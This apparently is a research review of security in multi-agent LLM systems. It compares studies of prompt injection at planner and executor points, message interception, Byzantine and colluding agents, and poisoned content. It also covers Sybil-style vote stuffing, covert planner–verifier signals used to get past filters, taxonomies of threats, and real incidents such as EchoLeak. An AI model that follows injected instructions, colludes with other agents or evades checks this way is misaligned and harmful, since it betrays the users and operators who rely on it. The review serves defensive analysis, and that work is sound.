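| Study | Position | Knowledge | What the attacker can alter | Malicious agents at the start | What a success rate counts |
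|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, planner and executor | On the path between user, planner and executor | Not stated; injection texts adapted from Dong and colleagues | Adds text to one message | None | Pairs of a customer task and an attack, apparently 140 |
| Dong and colleagues | User, message path, or access to profiles | Model family, judging by the injection texts | The request, one message, or one profile | None or one | 840 pairs for each injection goal; 40 requests for each user-level goal |
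| He and colleagues, interception | On the path to one agent | The task and that agent's incoming messages | The messages that reach that agent | None | Problems in a test set, such as 164 programming tasks |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | User, outside content, or member | Roles and tools, but not model details | Requests, tool results, profiles and the set of tools | None, one or two | 50 cases for each attack, model and set-up |
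| Paul and Nandy | User or outside content | Not stated; attack texts refined by trial | Content that agents read | None | 50 attempts for each route |

### Reaching the planner or the executor

He and colleagues ran the planner and the executor on AgentDojo's banking tasks and added an attack text to one of three messages: the request that the planner receives (the planner's start), the planner's instructions to the executor (the executor's start), or the executor's report, which the planner reads next (the executor's end). The planner always ran on GPT-5-mini, and the executor on either GPT-5-mini or the smaller GPT-5-nano.

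Dong and colleagues used the same three points in PEAR, across all four of its task areas (banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack). The last column below gives their results for a GPT-5-mini planner with a GPT-5-nano executor. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Injection point | Goal | He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini executor | He and colleagues, GPT-5-nano executor | Dong and colleagues, GPT-5-nano executor |
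|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's start | Harmful action | 87.1 | 92.1 | 82.0 |
| Planner's start | Privacy leak | 87.1 | 92.1 | 72.7 |
| Executor's start | Harmful action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Executor's start | Privacy leak | 11.4 | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| Executor's end | Harmful action | 95.7 | 96.4 | 76.1 |
| Executor's end | Privacy leak | 95.7 | 96.4 | 57.4 |

In the banking test, the attack usually worked when the planner read the text and almost never when only the executor did. GPT-5-mini followed the text as a planner and nearly always ignored it as an executor, so a difference between models doesn't explain the result. Dong and colleagues suggest that misleading the planner distorts the whole plan, while misleading the executor spoils only one step. An executor may also recognise an unrelated request more easily because it already has a specific instruction, although neither team tested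 this.

The customer would often not notice the attack, because their task would still succeed. With GPT-5-mini in both roles and the text in the executor's report, the attack succeeded in 95.7% of runs and the customer's task in 87.9%, so both succeeded in at least 83.6%.

He and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "largely goal-agnostic", meaning it hardly depends on what the attacker wants. The evidence for this is weak, because in five of the six combinations of injection point and executor, the rows for privacy and harm have the same attack success and the same share of customer tasks completed, to two decimal places.

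The percentages all fit 140 runs per combination, which is the number of banking pairs in PEAR. Two separate sets of 140 runs, each with a true success rate of 90%, would produce exactly the same count only about 8% of the time. Here the counts matched four times, not counting the pair of zeros. The rows may contain the same runs twice, or the two evaluators may have counted the same event. In either case, the rows are not two independent tests of whether the goal matters. The goal did make a difference in the only combination where the rows differ, with 11.4% for privacy and zero for harm.

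PEAR tests the claim better, and its results suggest the opposite. With the same planner and executor models, harmful actions succeeded more often than privacy leaks at every injection point, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

The two studies also disagree about the executor's start, where Dong and colleagues found success rates above 50% and He and colleagues found a rate of zero for banking. Only 140 of Dong and colleagues' 840 pairs involve banking, so both results could be right if no banking attack worked and about 73% of the other harmful attacks did. Small differences in the attack texts could also explain the gap. He and colleagues do not discuss it, and a bank should not rely on their finding of zero successful attacks.

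PEAR also compares attackers with different levels of access. With the same pair of models, harmful requests from a malicious user succeeded 85.0% of the time, text added at the planner's start 82.0%, and changes to the planner's profile 84.4%. These similar rates don't show that extra access is worth almost nothing, because the malicious user asks for the harmful act directly, while injected text has to compete with an honest customer's request. Dong and colleagues also used only 40 requests in the user-level tests, running each five times.

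### Intercepting the messages to one agent

The attacker in the interception study has less freedom than a rogue server engineer. The attacker can read and manipulate the messages that reach one victim agent, but cannot change agents' profiles, tools or other agents' messages. The attacker knows the task but not the topology or the models. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, judges how well its last instruction served the attacker's goal, and writes a new instruction that suits the victim's role.

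The study tried two goals on systems built with AutoGen and Camel, two toolkits for connecting agents. In the targeted attack on multiple-choice questions, the system had to move the correct answer four letters along, so that B became F. In the other attack, the system had to refuse to help. These are the AutoGen results for biology questions, with GPT-4o in every agent:

| Topology | Number of agents | Victim | Chosen wrong answer (%) | Refusal (%) |
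|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | Second agent | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Tree | 6 | Lower-level agent | 40.7 | 93.7 |
| Tree | 6 | Upper-level agent | 67.4 | 97.3 |
| Complete graph | 3 | Second agent | 43.9 | 94.9 |
| Complete graph | 3 | Third agent | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Random links | 4 | Second agent | 51.5 | 89.2 |

He et al. conclude that simple structures such as the chain are highly vulnerable and that structures with two-way discussion are more resilient, but much of this apparent protection came from the choice of victim. The chain does much worse than the complete graph when the victim is always the second agent. When the victim is the third agent, which speaks last, the complete graph does slightly worse than the chain.

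Other things changed along with the topology. The tree had twice as many agents as the chain, so one victim was a smaller part of the group. In the chain and the tree, the last agent gave the answer, while in the other two structures a separate language model judged the discussion. The experiment shows that all four designs can fail, but it can't say how much the pattern of links matters on its own. (For Camel, the targeted figures for the tree and the complete graph are swapped between two of the study's tables, so they are harder to use.)

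The task also made a large difference. When the goal was to slip an extra function into a program, the attack on the lower-level agent in the tree succeeded 90.4% of the time on 164 programming tasks. The function had a harmless name but scanned the user's files. The program still worked, so the other agents had little reason to object, whereas an answer of F to a question with four options is an obvious mistake.

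The attacker's skill also affected the success rate. For the second agent in the complete graph, the targeted attack succeeded 13.6% of the time with the least persuasive instructions, 30.3% with a stronger version and 43.9% with the strongest, even though the attackers had the same position, knowledge and powers.

The team also tried the extra-function attack on two existing systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, it succeeded on at least 75% of tasks whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it never worked when the victim was the product chief or the chief executive, but it worked on 52.7% of the 164 tasks when the victim was the technology chief and on 60.1% when it was the programmer. ChatDev specifies what its agents should produce in each phase, which left the attacker little room to act before the coding phase.

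On these tasks, an interceptor who picked one of the four tested ChatDev agents at random would succeed about 28% of the time, while one who knew from the topology to pick the programmer would succeed 60% of the time. The threat model assumes that the attacker lacks this knowledge, but the highest success rates for ChatDev require either having it or guessing correctly.

### One malicious agent or two

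Kavathekar and colleagues assume the attacker controls one or two agents in a group of four, through malicious instructions added to those agents' profiles. A "Byzantine" agent returns false or useless results, and two colluding agents work towards a harmful act. Their benchmark covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with ten cases per attack in each field.

Averaged over ten models, the single Byzantine agent succeeded in 44% of cases with a central orchestrator, 47% when agents took turns in a fixed order, and 47% when they chose who went next. Two colluding agents succeeded in 4%, 13% and 3% of cases in the same three set-ups. The two attacks have different success criteria, so the lower rates don't mean that a second malicious agent makes an attack weaker. The Byzantine agent succeeds if the task fails or the output is misleading, while collusion counts as a success only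 if both agents use their malicious tools.

If only one of the two agents has to use its tools, collusion succeeds in 22%, 34% and 22% of cases. That is still below the Byzantine rate, but making a task fail is easier than carrying out a particular harmful act. An experiment would have to keep the goal fixed and change only the number of malicious agents to show what a second one adds. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B must also contain an error, because they show both agents using their tools in 34% of cases but at least one doing so in only 20%.

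Each rate is based on 50 cases, so one case changes it by two percentage points. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so small differences between two models may be due to chance.

In another test, a malicious agent tried to persuade the others without doing anything harmful itself, and it failed in every field, model and set-up. In the interception study, however, more persuasive instructions tripled the success rate. The results may differ because an interceptor controls what the victim receives, whereas agents in a conversation with a persuasive member still hear from everyone else. The studies also used different tasks and goals, so this explanation needs a direct test.

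Some attacks in TAMAS also give a seemingly ordinary attacker unusual access. In its direct prompt injection, the attacker adds an instruction to the user's request and puts a malicious tool in the agents' toolkit. The attack succeeds when an agent uses that tool, which happened in 82% of cases on average with the central orchestrator. An attacker who could only type into a chat box would have to find a legitimate tool that does similar damage.

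### An attacker who controls only content

Paul and Nandy's attacker can write user input and plant text in documents, databases and the replies of outside services, but never controls an agent directly. The target system analyses financial documents using six agents: an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. An attempt succeeds when the target agent does something outside its permitted role.

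The study tested 14 routes with 50 attack texts each. Three routes go through user input, four through tool results and four through messages between agents. The last three interfere with how the orchestrator assigns work, combines results or decides to stop.

Their main percentages have different denominators:

| Reported figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 67% | Six agents, of which four were vulnerable to at least one attack |
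| 43% | 200 attempts through tool results |
| 31% | 200 attempts through messages between agents |
| 28% | 150 attempts to manipulate the orchestrator's coordination |
| 19% | 150 attempts through user input |
| 31.2% | All 700 attempts |

Each of these attempts was made on three models, and Paul and Nandy report only the highest rate for each route. If one model is weakest against poisoned documents and another against altered tool descriptions, the 43% combines the worst results of both, and no single system may be that vulnerable.

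The 67% is also less informative than it looks, because an agent counts as vulnerable after one success and more attempts can only raise the figure. The routes with named targets aim only at the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents. The compliance and output agents may have done better mainly because fewer attacks targeted them.

Attack routes through internal messages do not fit easily with the assumption that the attacker controls only outside content. In one such route, "response poisoning", an already compromised agent puts instructions in its output. Paul and Nandy do not say whether each attempt starts with planted outside content or with the compromised agent. If it starts with the agent, the 31% rate does not account for the difficulty of compromising that agent, and the rate for the whole attack would be lower.

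### Who could attack like this?

Planting text in a document is by far the easiest of these attacks, because anyone who can send the customer a bill can do it. The banking test may be relevant to this attacker, since text from a bill reaches the planner through the executor's report, which is where injection worked best. But He and colleagues added their text to a finished report, whereas an executor reading a real bill might leave the planted text out of its report.

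Intercepting messages is harder. The interception study cites systems whose agents run on different servers and communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. Some systems work this way, but the bank's planner and executor could easily run in the same program and exchange messages without a network. If they run on separate servers, ordinary encryption should keep a stranger on the network from reading or changing their messages.

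Only people who run, or have broken into, a system where the messages are readable, such as a router, a message queue or a hosting service, could still change one agent's incoming messages. Many of them could change much more than that. The study therefore assumes access that few people have, but gives its attacker less power than that access would usually bring.

Signing messages also works better against some attackers than others. Paul and Nandy added a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message, which took three milliseconds, and the attack success rate for internal messages fell from 31% to 2.8%. A signature can reveal that someone altered a message in transit, but a compromised agent can sign its own poisoned message. Paul and Nandy nevertheless count response poisoning among the attacks that signing prevents. The record of origin might help against it, but only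 if the receiving agent has a rule about which origins to distrust.

Supplying a malicious agent is difficult when one company writes every profile and runs every agent, because the attacker would have to be an insider or someone who had broken in. It becomes much easier once the bank's assistant works with agents from other companies, because the owner of an outside agent can give it dishonest instructions. The *Position* paper warns that the Agent2Agent protocol makes such attacks more feasible, through fake credentials and weak checks on agent profiles. TAMAS represents both the insider and the dishonest owner by changing a profile, although the two would need very different opportunities.

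Tool suppliers are another realistic source of attacks. Chu lists a real incident in which a Model Context Protocol server for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind-copying them. The attacker didn't need to control an agent, because the agents were already using the tool.

It makes sense to begin with a single malicious agent because that is the smallest possible compromise. If one agent is enough to defeat the system, there is little need to test two. A dishonest supplier, a stolen password or a poisoned document might well affect only one agent at first. Many test systems are also so small that adding a second malicious agent would make the test less informative. In a group of three, it would give the attacker a majority, so the attacker's success would show little.

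But assuming a limited number of faulty agents can be too optimistic when the agents resemble each other. If five agents run on the same model and read the same doctored document, a text that fools one will probably fool several, so a system built to handle one fault may have five. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models, prompts and sources can make agents behave alike without colluding.

### What the one-third bound promises

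Computer scientists have studied groups with dishonest members since long before language models. In the classical Byzantine problem, members must reach a common decision by exchanging messages, although some of them may lie and tell different members different things. A suitable procedure can guarantee agreement if fewer than one third of the members are faulty. With $n$ members and $f$ faulty ones, the condition is:

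$$f < \frac{n}{3}$$

Three agents are too few to reach agreement reliably if one of them lies. Suppose agent B tells agent A that the group should pay a bill, but agent C tells A that B said not to pay. Either B told them different things or C is lying, and A cannot tell which.

Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A, C and D each compare what B told them with what the other two say B told them, and go with the majority. If B is honest, at most one of the others is lying, so the majority matches what B said. If B is the liar, then A, C and D are honest and all end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

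The condition allows no faulty agents in a group of two or three, one in a group of four to six, and two in a group of seven. Yang and colleagues give the example of three malicious agents among seven, one more than the condition allows. If members can sign messages, C can no longer misquote B. Some procedures can then tolerate more faults if messages arrive within a known time.

The bound's guarantee holds only if the agents follow such a procedure. In TAMAS, one Byzantine agent in a group of four is within the bound, yet the attack succeeded in nearly half of the cases. Those agents were working on a task together and had no procedure for cross-checking each other's reports. The same applies to the tree in the interception study, where one victim among six agents is also within the bound.

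Even the right procedure guarantees only agreement. If all the honest agents begin with the same view, the liars cannot change it, but that view may still be wrong. A doctored bill could persuade every honest agent that the attacker's account belongs to the electricity company, and they would then agree to send the payment there. The procedure also doesn't keep information secret, since one faulty member can leak whatever it has seen. And it doesn't protect against a dishonest executor that can make payments on its own, because that executor can pay without waiting for the vote.

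The condition also requires a fixed and known number of members. If two out of seven agents are malicious, the group is within the limit. If the attacker registers one more agent, three out of eight are malicious and the guarantee no longer holds. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one person appears under several identities. Where setting up another agent costs almost nothing, the attacker can keep adding them until the condition fails.

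Agents that can create others cause the same problem from the inside. Suppose an attacker compromises one agent in a group of ten, and that agent creates four helpers that follow its instructions. If each helper gets a vote, five of the fourteen members are malicious, which is more than a third. A threat model that assumes one malicious agent would be correct only at the start of this attack.

Yang and colleagues argue that a claim based on the share of faulty agents is incomplete unless the system specifies who may join, how it establishes identity and what trust a new agent inherits. One remedy would be to count owners instead of agents, so that a company gets one vote however many agents it runs, and a helper shares the vote of the agent that created it. The bank would then have to verify who owns each agent, and two companies that secretly cooperate would still get two votes. Experiments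 offer little guidance on how well such rules would work, because 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined keep the membership fixed.

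## Do researchers and practitioners sort attack objectives in the same way?

Researchers mostly sort attacks by the damage they do, while security guides for developers more often sort them by the part of the system under attack or the method used. Researchers also disagree among themselves. If an attacker gets the banking assistant to report a false balance, this can count as corrupted data, a loss of service, or no security failure at all, depending on the list. The choice of list affects what experiments find, because a benchmark measures only the objectives its designers thought to include.

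### The researchers' lists

He et al., who proposed the general attack formula, name slightly different goals in two parts of their paper. The introduction mentions breaking alignment, resource exhaustion and privacy leakage. The detailed section replaces breaking alignment with "harmful behavior" and adds performance degradation, which means making the system do its task badly. Harmful behaviour includes actions as well as harmful text, because agents can run destructive programs or make unauthorised payments.

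An and colleagues distinguish three attack objectives. Hijacking makes the system depart from the user's instruction and act as the attacker intends. Disruption lowers the share of tasks that the system completes. Exfiltration gets agents to reveal confidential information, such as personal details or access keys. *Breaking Agent Backbones* lists six: data exfiltration, content injection, decision and behaviour manipulation, denial of service, system and tool compromise, and content policy bypass.

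Yang and colleagues list seven risks that describe what goes wrong in a group of agents, regardless of what the attacker wanted. To illustrate them, suppose the bank adds three agents that check unusual payments by voting on them.

| Risk | What fails | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Harmful influence leaves the agent or context it entered and keeps working elsewhere | A planted line gets from the planner into the checkers' shared memory |
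| Independence | Agents that should give separate evidence come to depend on each other or on a common source | Two checkers secretly agree to approve every payment |
| Collective-decision integrity | An attacker changes a protected vote, consensus or other group decision | False evidence turns a majority against a payment into a majority for it |
| Trajectory and goal integrity | Interaction redirects a protected goal or course of action beyond an authorised limit | Messages turn a search for the cheapest tariff into a search for one supplier's tariff |
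| Confidentiality between agents | Protected information reaches an agent, group, service or observer with no right to it | The planner sends a full transaction history to an outside agent that needs one invoice number |
| Transitive authorisation | Instructions or delegated powers pass between agents and take effect outside their original purpose | Permission to pay one bill becomes permission to add a new payee |
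| Availability and resource isolation | An attack on something the agents share degrades the service for others | Junk messages fill the queue, so the checkers cannot respond |

One attack can cause several of these failures. A planted instruction could spread, sway a vote, gain access to a tool and then leak data. Yang and colleagues assembled that chain from separate papers, and no single study has demonstrated all of it. They found many studies of spread and of manipulated group decisions, but little direct evidence on redirected goals. Their direct evidence on attacks against shared resources comes from one attack, CORBA, in which agents pass blocking behaviour to each other.

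The next table compares the lists by applying each group's definitions to the same events. None of the groups published this comparison, and some placements are debatable.

| What happens | Traditional category | He and colleagues | An and colleagues | *Breaking Agent Backbones* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets the assistant to explain how to forge a cheque | No clear place | Harmful behaviour | No clear place | Content policy bypass | None by itself |
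| The assistant pays the attacker | Integrity | Harmful behaviour | Hijacking | System and tool compromise | Transitive authorisation, if the instruction passed between agents |
| It reports a false balance | Integrity | Performance degradation | Disruption | Content injection, or decision manipulation | None by itself |
| It favours one supplier over a cheaper one | Integrity | Performance degradation | Hijacking | Decision and behaviour manipulation | Trajectory and goal integrity, if interaction caused it |
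| It pays the bill at three times the usual computing cost | Availability, loosely | Resource exhausting | No clear place | Denial of service | None, unless other agents lose service |
| It never pays the bill | Availability | Resource exhausting or performance degradation | Disruption | Denial of service | Availability, if other agents lose service |
| It sends the customer's transactions to a stranger | Confidentiality | Privacy leakage | Exfiltration | Data exfiltration | Confidentiality between agents |
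| A planted instruction spreads but does nothing else | Integrity, if agents' memories are protected | No clear place | A means only | System and tool compromise | Containment |
| Two checkers collude, but the decision is right | No clear place | No clear place | No clear place | No clear place | Independence |
| An attacker swings the checkers' vote | Integrity | Performance degradation | Disruption or hijacking | Decision and behaviour manipulation | Collective-decision integrity |
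| Permission to pay one bill adds a new payee | Integrity | Harmful behaviour | Hijacking | System and tool compromise | Transitive authorisation |

The lists agree most on leaked data, although they differ on which data to protect. An and colleagues give personal identifiers and access keys as examples, while Yang and colleagues also include the agents' prompts and the pattern of links between agents.

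Harmful advice doesn't fit these categories well because two of the definitions assume an honest user. Hijacking means departing from the user's instruction, but a system that tells a bank customer how to forge a cheque when he asks has followed his instruction. None of the bank's data has leaked or changed, and the service is still running. *Breaking Agent Backbones* has a category for such requests, and in one of its tests the attacker tries to make a mental health chatbot swear.

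### Where a wrong answer belongs

A false balance is traditionally a breach of integrity, but An and colleagues class misleading information as disruption because it lowers the task success rate. The same category includes attacks that stop agents from coordinating. *Breaking Agent Backbones* interprets availability even more broadly. In one test, a poisoned memory is meant to make a personal assistant talk only about Winnie the Pooh. The paper counts this as denial of service, even though the assistant still replies to every message.

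A benchmark that counts both false answers and missing answers as disruption could give the same score to a system that misleads people and one that fails openly. There is a case for grouping them, since an operator who has promised that the assistant will complete tasks sees both as failures. But a bank customer is worse off with a false answer. She can ring the bank if the assistant reports an error, but if it tells her she has £2,000 when she has £200, she may spend money she doesn't have.

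He and colleagues separate wrong answers from exhausted resources, which avoids most of this problem. The two can still occur together, since an overloaded planner may time out and leave the executor with half a plan. Yang and colleagues are stricter, counting lower accuracy as a security failure only if it violates a property stated in advance, such as "the balance shown must match the bank's ledger." Once a study has stated such a property, it matters much less whether researchers classify the failure under integrity or availability.

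### Is spread an objective or a means?

For An and colleagues, spread between agents is the way an attack reaches one of their three objectives. They measure it with a separate index, which gives more weight to malicious agents further from the final response. If $L_i$ is the smallest number of steps from malicious agent $i$ to that response, and $\text{ASR}_i$ is the attack success rate when agent $i$ is malicious, the index is:

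$$\text{PVI} = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\,\text{ASR}_i$$

Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time from an agent two steps away and 60% of the time from an agent one step away. Weighting these rates by two thirds and one third, respectively, gives an index of 40%, compared with a plain average of 45%. Both rates count only attacks that reach their objective in the final response, so a planted instruction that enters every agent's memory without affecting that response adds nothing to the index.

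*Breaking Agent Backbones* treats spread as a separate objective, with an entry for propagating an attack through a model's output. Yang and colleagues also count a containment failure as a risk, even if no other harm has followed yet. Sharma and colleagues go furthest, because their definition of cascading injection, described earlier, measures success only by the number of compromised agents.

Treating spread as a means to an end works well when a test stops at the agents' answer and they keep no memory afterward. It works less well when agents have lasting memory, because a copied instruction can still affect them after the bank has deleted the original bill. The bank would also have to find and delete every copy the agents stored. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, so there is little evidence on how hard this cleanup would be.

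### Collusion, votes and delegated authority

Suppose two of the three checkers secretly coordinate and approve a legitimate payment. The money goes to the right place, nothing leaks and the bill is paid on time, so confidentiality, integrity and availability all seem intact. But the bank believes it has three separate opinions when it has two. If the next payment is fraudulent, the same pair can outvote the honest checker and approve it. Even without a secret agreement, checkers that share a model or read the same poisoned document may make the same mistake.

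A corrupted vote can be classified as an integrity violation, but a defender can't tell from that label what to inspect. Yang and colleagues cite *Lying with Truths*, a study in which individually truthful reports lead a group to a false belief. A filter that checks each message for accuracy would not flag them.

Misused delegation is also hard to detect from a single message. In control-flow hijacking, text from outside passes through honest agents to one that can run code or send email. Each handoff may look valid to the agent that receives it, so the violation is clear only to someone who traces the instruction back to its source. An and colleagues would count the hijacking as a success if the last agent did what the attacker wanted. If a final check blocked the email, they would not, although an outsider's instruction had reached an agent that could send email.

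These gaps are mostly in the lists rather than the mathematics. The formula from He and colleagues can take collusion as an objective if someone writes an evaluator for it. With a longer list, adding up successes by risk can count the same attack several times, because the seven risks overlap and one attack may appear under three of them. The list is also a poor fit for harm that one agent could do alone, which many of the experiments described earlier measured.

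### OWASP's guide and its proposed extension

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies a general list of agent threats to systems with several agents. The guide uses MAESTRO, a method for finding threats in each layer of a system's architecture, which Huang introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025).

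OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) provides the general list, which has 17 threats in its December edition. The threats are named for different kinds of things. "Memory poisoning" names the part under attack, "identity spoofing" a method, "resource overload" a result, and "repudiation and untraceability" a lack of records. Four entries deal mainly with multi-agent systems: poisoned communication, rogue agents, human attacks that exploit delegation and trust between agents, and attacks on flaws in protocols such as A2A.

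None of the 17 threats in OWASP's list is named after information leaks. Leaks appear as consequences of other threats, such as misused tools or manipulated goals, and OWASP leaves general risks of language models to its other guides. A team that chose attack objectives from this list alone could therefore overlook information leaks, the objective researchers agree on most.

Sorting by component is practical because developers can do it without guessing what an attacker wants. OWASP asks them, for example, whether the agent plans its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel-booking agent's memory records chartered flights as free. OWASP classifies this as memory poisoning, so the developer knows to protect the memory. Classifying it as "hijacking" would describe the result, unpaid flights, but wouldn't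 show the developer where to put the safeguard.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 further classes of threat in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judge that OWASP's guide does not cover ten of them and partly covers the other seven. The ten include covert coordination, in which a planner and a verifier develop a private signal to get past a filter, and unsafe delegation, in which a verifier inherits permissions and starts carrying out tasks. A third is the use of several models that each look safe alone but together produce something harmful. The seven include collusion, for example when a verifier keeps the group's success rate high by approving everything an executor does.

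Their extension adds much of what was missing on group failures, but some of their judgments may be too harsh or out of date. They write that the guide's delegation threats leave out inherited roles, but the December 2025 edition of the general list includes "dynamic role inheritance" as a common cause of compromised privileges.

Many of the proposed classes also have no attacker. In "reasoning collapse", for instance, a planner gives vague subgoals to an executor, which then tries impossible actions. In another class, a security filter removes part of a database query and causes a wrong result. OWASP's list is inconsistent about whether a threat requires an attacker. Its summary of misaligned and deceptive behaviour describes strategies that arise without direct malicious input, but its longer description of the same threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. He and colleagues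 also leave this unclear. To show the danger of unauthorised transactions, they cite a report that OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 without permission, but they do not mention an attacker.

Accidents like these can do as much damage as attacks, and a bank should test for them. But an attack success rate cannot measure them, because nobody has attempted an attack.

### A catalogue of 193 threats

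Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, produced a much longer list and used it to grade 16 security frameworks. They first wrote a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters. They then had a language model search the description for threats and explain why each one differed from the known risks of single models. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates this produced, and the published taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories.

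Only one of the nine entries in the catalogue, data leakage, is an attack objective. The others include injection, memory poisoning and trust exploitation, which are methods, and non-determinism, which is a property of the models. The catalogue is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses than for deciding which outcomes to measure.

Requiring a multi-agent explanation for every threat also produced some weak explanations. One entry concerns attackers who exploit the way a model divides a problem into branches, but its "multi-agent distinction" only compares two styles of reasoning that a single model can use. Another describes a browser extension that hijacks keyboard shortcuts to approve an action, which is also a danger with a single agent.

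Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on a three-point scale for every threat. OWASP's collection of agent guides had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, or 126 of the 193 threats. Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers a majority of any single category. These statements contradict each other if "coverage" means the same thing in both. The overall figure is a weighted average of the nine categories, so at least one category must have coverage of at least 65.3%. The overall figure probably includes partial coverage. For Cisco's scanner for the A2A protocol, for example, Nguyen and colleagues report 28 sections above the lowest score, and only one of these has the highest.

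Across all 16 frameworks, the categories with the lowest average scores were non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). If the scale runs from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage, an average of 1.340 means that at most 34% of the scores for data leakage were above the minimum. The practitioners' frameworks are therefore weak on data leakage, the objective that every researchers' list includes.

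The percentages depend on how the threats are divided into entries. One numbered group, on workflows, has at least 111 entries, while a group on approval screens has three. Splitting one well-covered threat into five entries would raise a framework's score without making anyone safer.

These scores also depend on the grader. Nguyen and colleagues gave NIST's risk management framework, taken together with its companion on attacks, a moderate score in 84 categories. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to the Model Context Protocol, rates the coverage of the same framework, without the companion, as "None". The two taxonomies cover different threats, and general guidance on managing risks may earn partial credit from one grader and nothing from another. *MCP-38* also illustrates the trouble with overlapping categories. A "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after users trust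 it, falls into several of OWASP's categories and has no single match.

### Attacks on real products

*Case Studies*, part of a separate playbook on threat modelling, describes the examples in OWASP's multi-agent guide as plausible scenarios based on common designs, so case studies in guides are not necessarily real incidents. One of the examples, an expense-claims system, has only one agent.

Three attacks on products in use became public in 2025. In EchoLeak, a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. In the second, a malicious calendar invitation could plant lasting instructions in Google's Gemini, which might later operate devices in the user's home. In the third, the Postmark email server listed by Chu secretly copied messages to an outsider. The same lists classify these attacks as follows.

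| Attack | Traditional category | He and colleagues | An and colleagues | *Breaking Agent Backbones* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Confidentiality | Privacy leakage | Exfiltration | Data exfiltration | Confidentiality, but only one agent is involved |
| Gemini invitation | Integrity | Harmful behaviour | Hijacking | System and tool compromise | Containment, if a later session is a new context |
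| Postmark server | Confidentiality | Privacy leakage | Poor fit | Outside its scope | Confidentiality, if the server served several agents |

EchoLeak and the Gemini attack fit the lists of objectives well. The Postmark server is harder to place. An and colleagues define exfiltration as inducing agents to reveal information, but in this case the agents sent ordinary emails and the server's code leaked them. *Breaking Agent Backbones* excludes such traditional software attacks.

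According to Nguyen and colleagues, OWASP's top ten for agents lists EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking and the Gemini attack as an example of memory poisoning. These labels describe how the attacks worked, so someone searching OWASP's categories for data theft could miss EchoLeak, even though it resulted in data theft.

None of the three accounts describes one agent misleading another. Nguyen and colleagues still list EchoLeak in a table of new attacks on multi-agent architectures. EchoLeak shows that outside text can control a deployed assistant, which is a danger to any group of agents that includes one, but it is not evidence that having several agents made the attack worse.

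A demonstrated weakness also doesn't show how common attacks are. EchoLeak's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, records that the flaw existed but doesn't count victims. Laboratory success rates don't measure how common attacks are either. Nguyen and colleagues quote rates of 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4% from *The Dark Side of LLMs*, the study of agents that installed malicious software. These match 7, 9 and 14 models out of 17, probably from an earlier version of the test on 18 models described at the start. They are the shares of tested models that proved vulnerable. Calculating a rate of real attacks would require counting how many deployed systems attackers targeted and how many of those attempts worked.

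## When has an attack broken the alignment of a multi-agent system?

Researchers describe a system's alignment as broken when it does or says something harmful that its training or rules should have made it refuse. The user may want the harmful output, as when a bank customer asks the assistant for a threatening letter to his neighbour and it writes one. The user may also be the victim, as when a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill and it sends £500 to a fraudster who hid an instruction in the bill. A test designed for one of these cases can give the wrong result in the other.

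### Whose wishes does the system fail?

The man with the letter is the attacker, whom Yang and colleagues would call a user-level adversary. The system does what he wants, but it fails the neighbour and the developer, whose rules forbid threats. The woman with the bill is the victim of an external adversary. The system fails her, but it may not break any of the developer's rules, since making payments is its job.

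What an evaluator has to check therefore depends on whether the user is malicious or honest. With a malicious user, the request is harmful, so the attack succeeds if the system completes the task, and the system should refuse. With an honest user, everyone except the attacker wants the task completed. The system should pay the electricity company and ignore the hidden line, since refusing would leave the bill unpaid. An evaluator can recognise a threatening letter from the text alone, but to judge the payment it also needs the customer's request, because a £500 transfer looks the same in the bank's records whether she wanted it or not.

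He et al. count both cases as "harmful behaviour", so researchers who adopt their definition still have to specify which kind of user they mean.

Some harm fits neither case. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless. Some tasks involve an attacker, such as the owner of a fake login page. Others have no attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to forward a document that happens to contain confidential passwords, and the agent causes harm by following the instruction. Ding and colleagues had to define harmful actions separately for each task. Their rules count submitting personal details to a phishing site as harmful, but not merely opening the site.

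### How evaluators check for harm

Each of the four evaluators in the table makes its own kind of mistake.

| Evaluator | What counts as harm | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A model reads the output or the log and calls it harmful | Alarming words with no usable content | Harmful text in harmless packaging |
| Running the code | The program does damage in a closed test environment | A test so loose that ordinary programs fail it | Code that needs a different machine or a live target |
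| Tool check | An agent called a forbidden tool | A call that failed or changed nothing | The same damage done with a permitted tool |
| State check | A file, account or database ends up in a forbidden state | An honest action with the same end state | Damage that the author of the test did not foresee |

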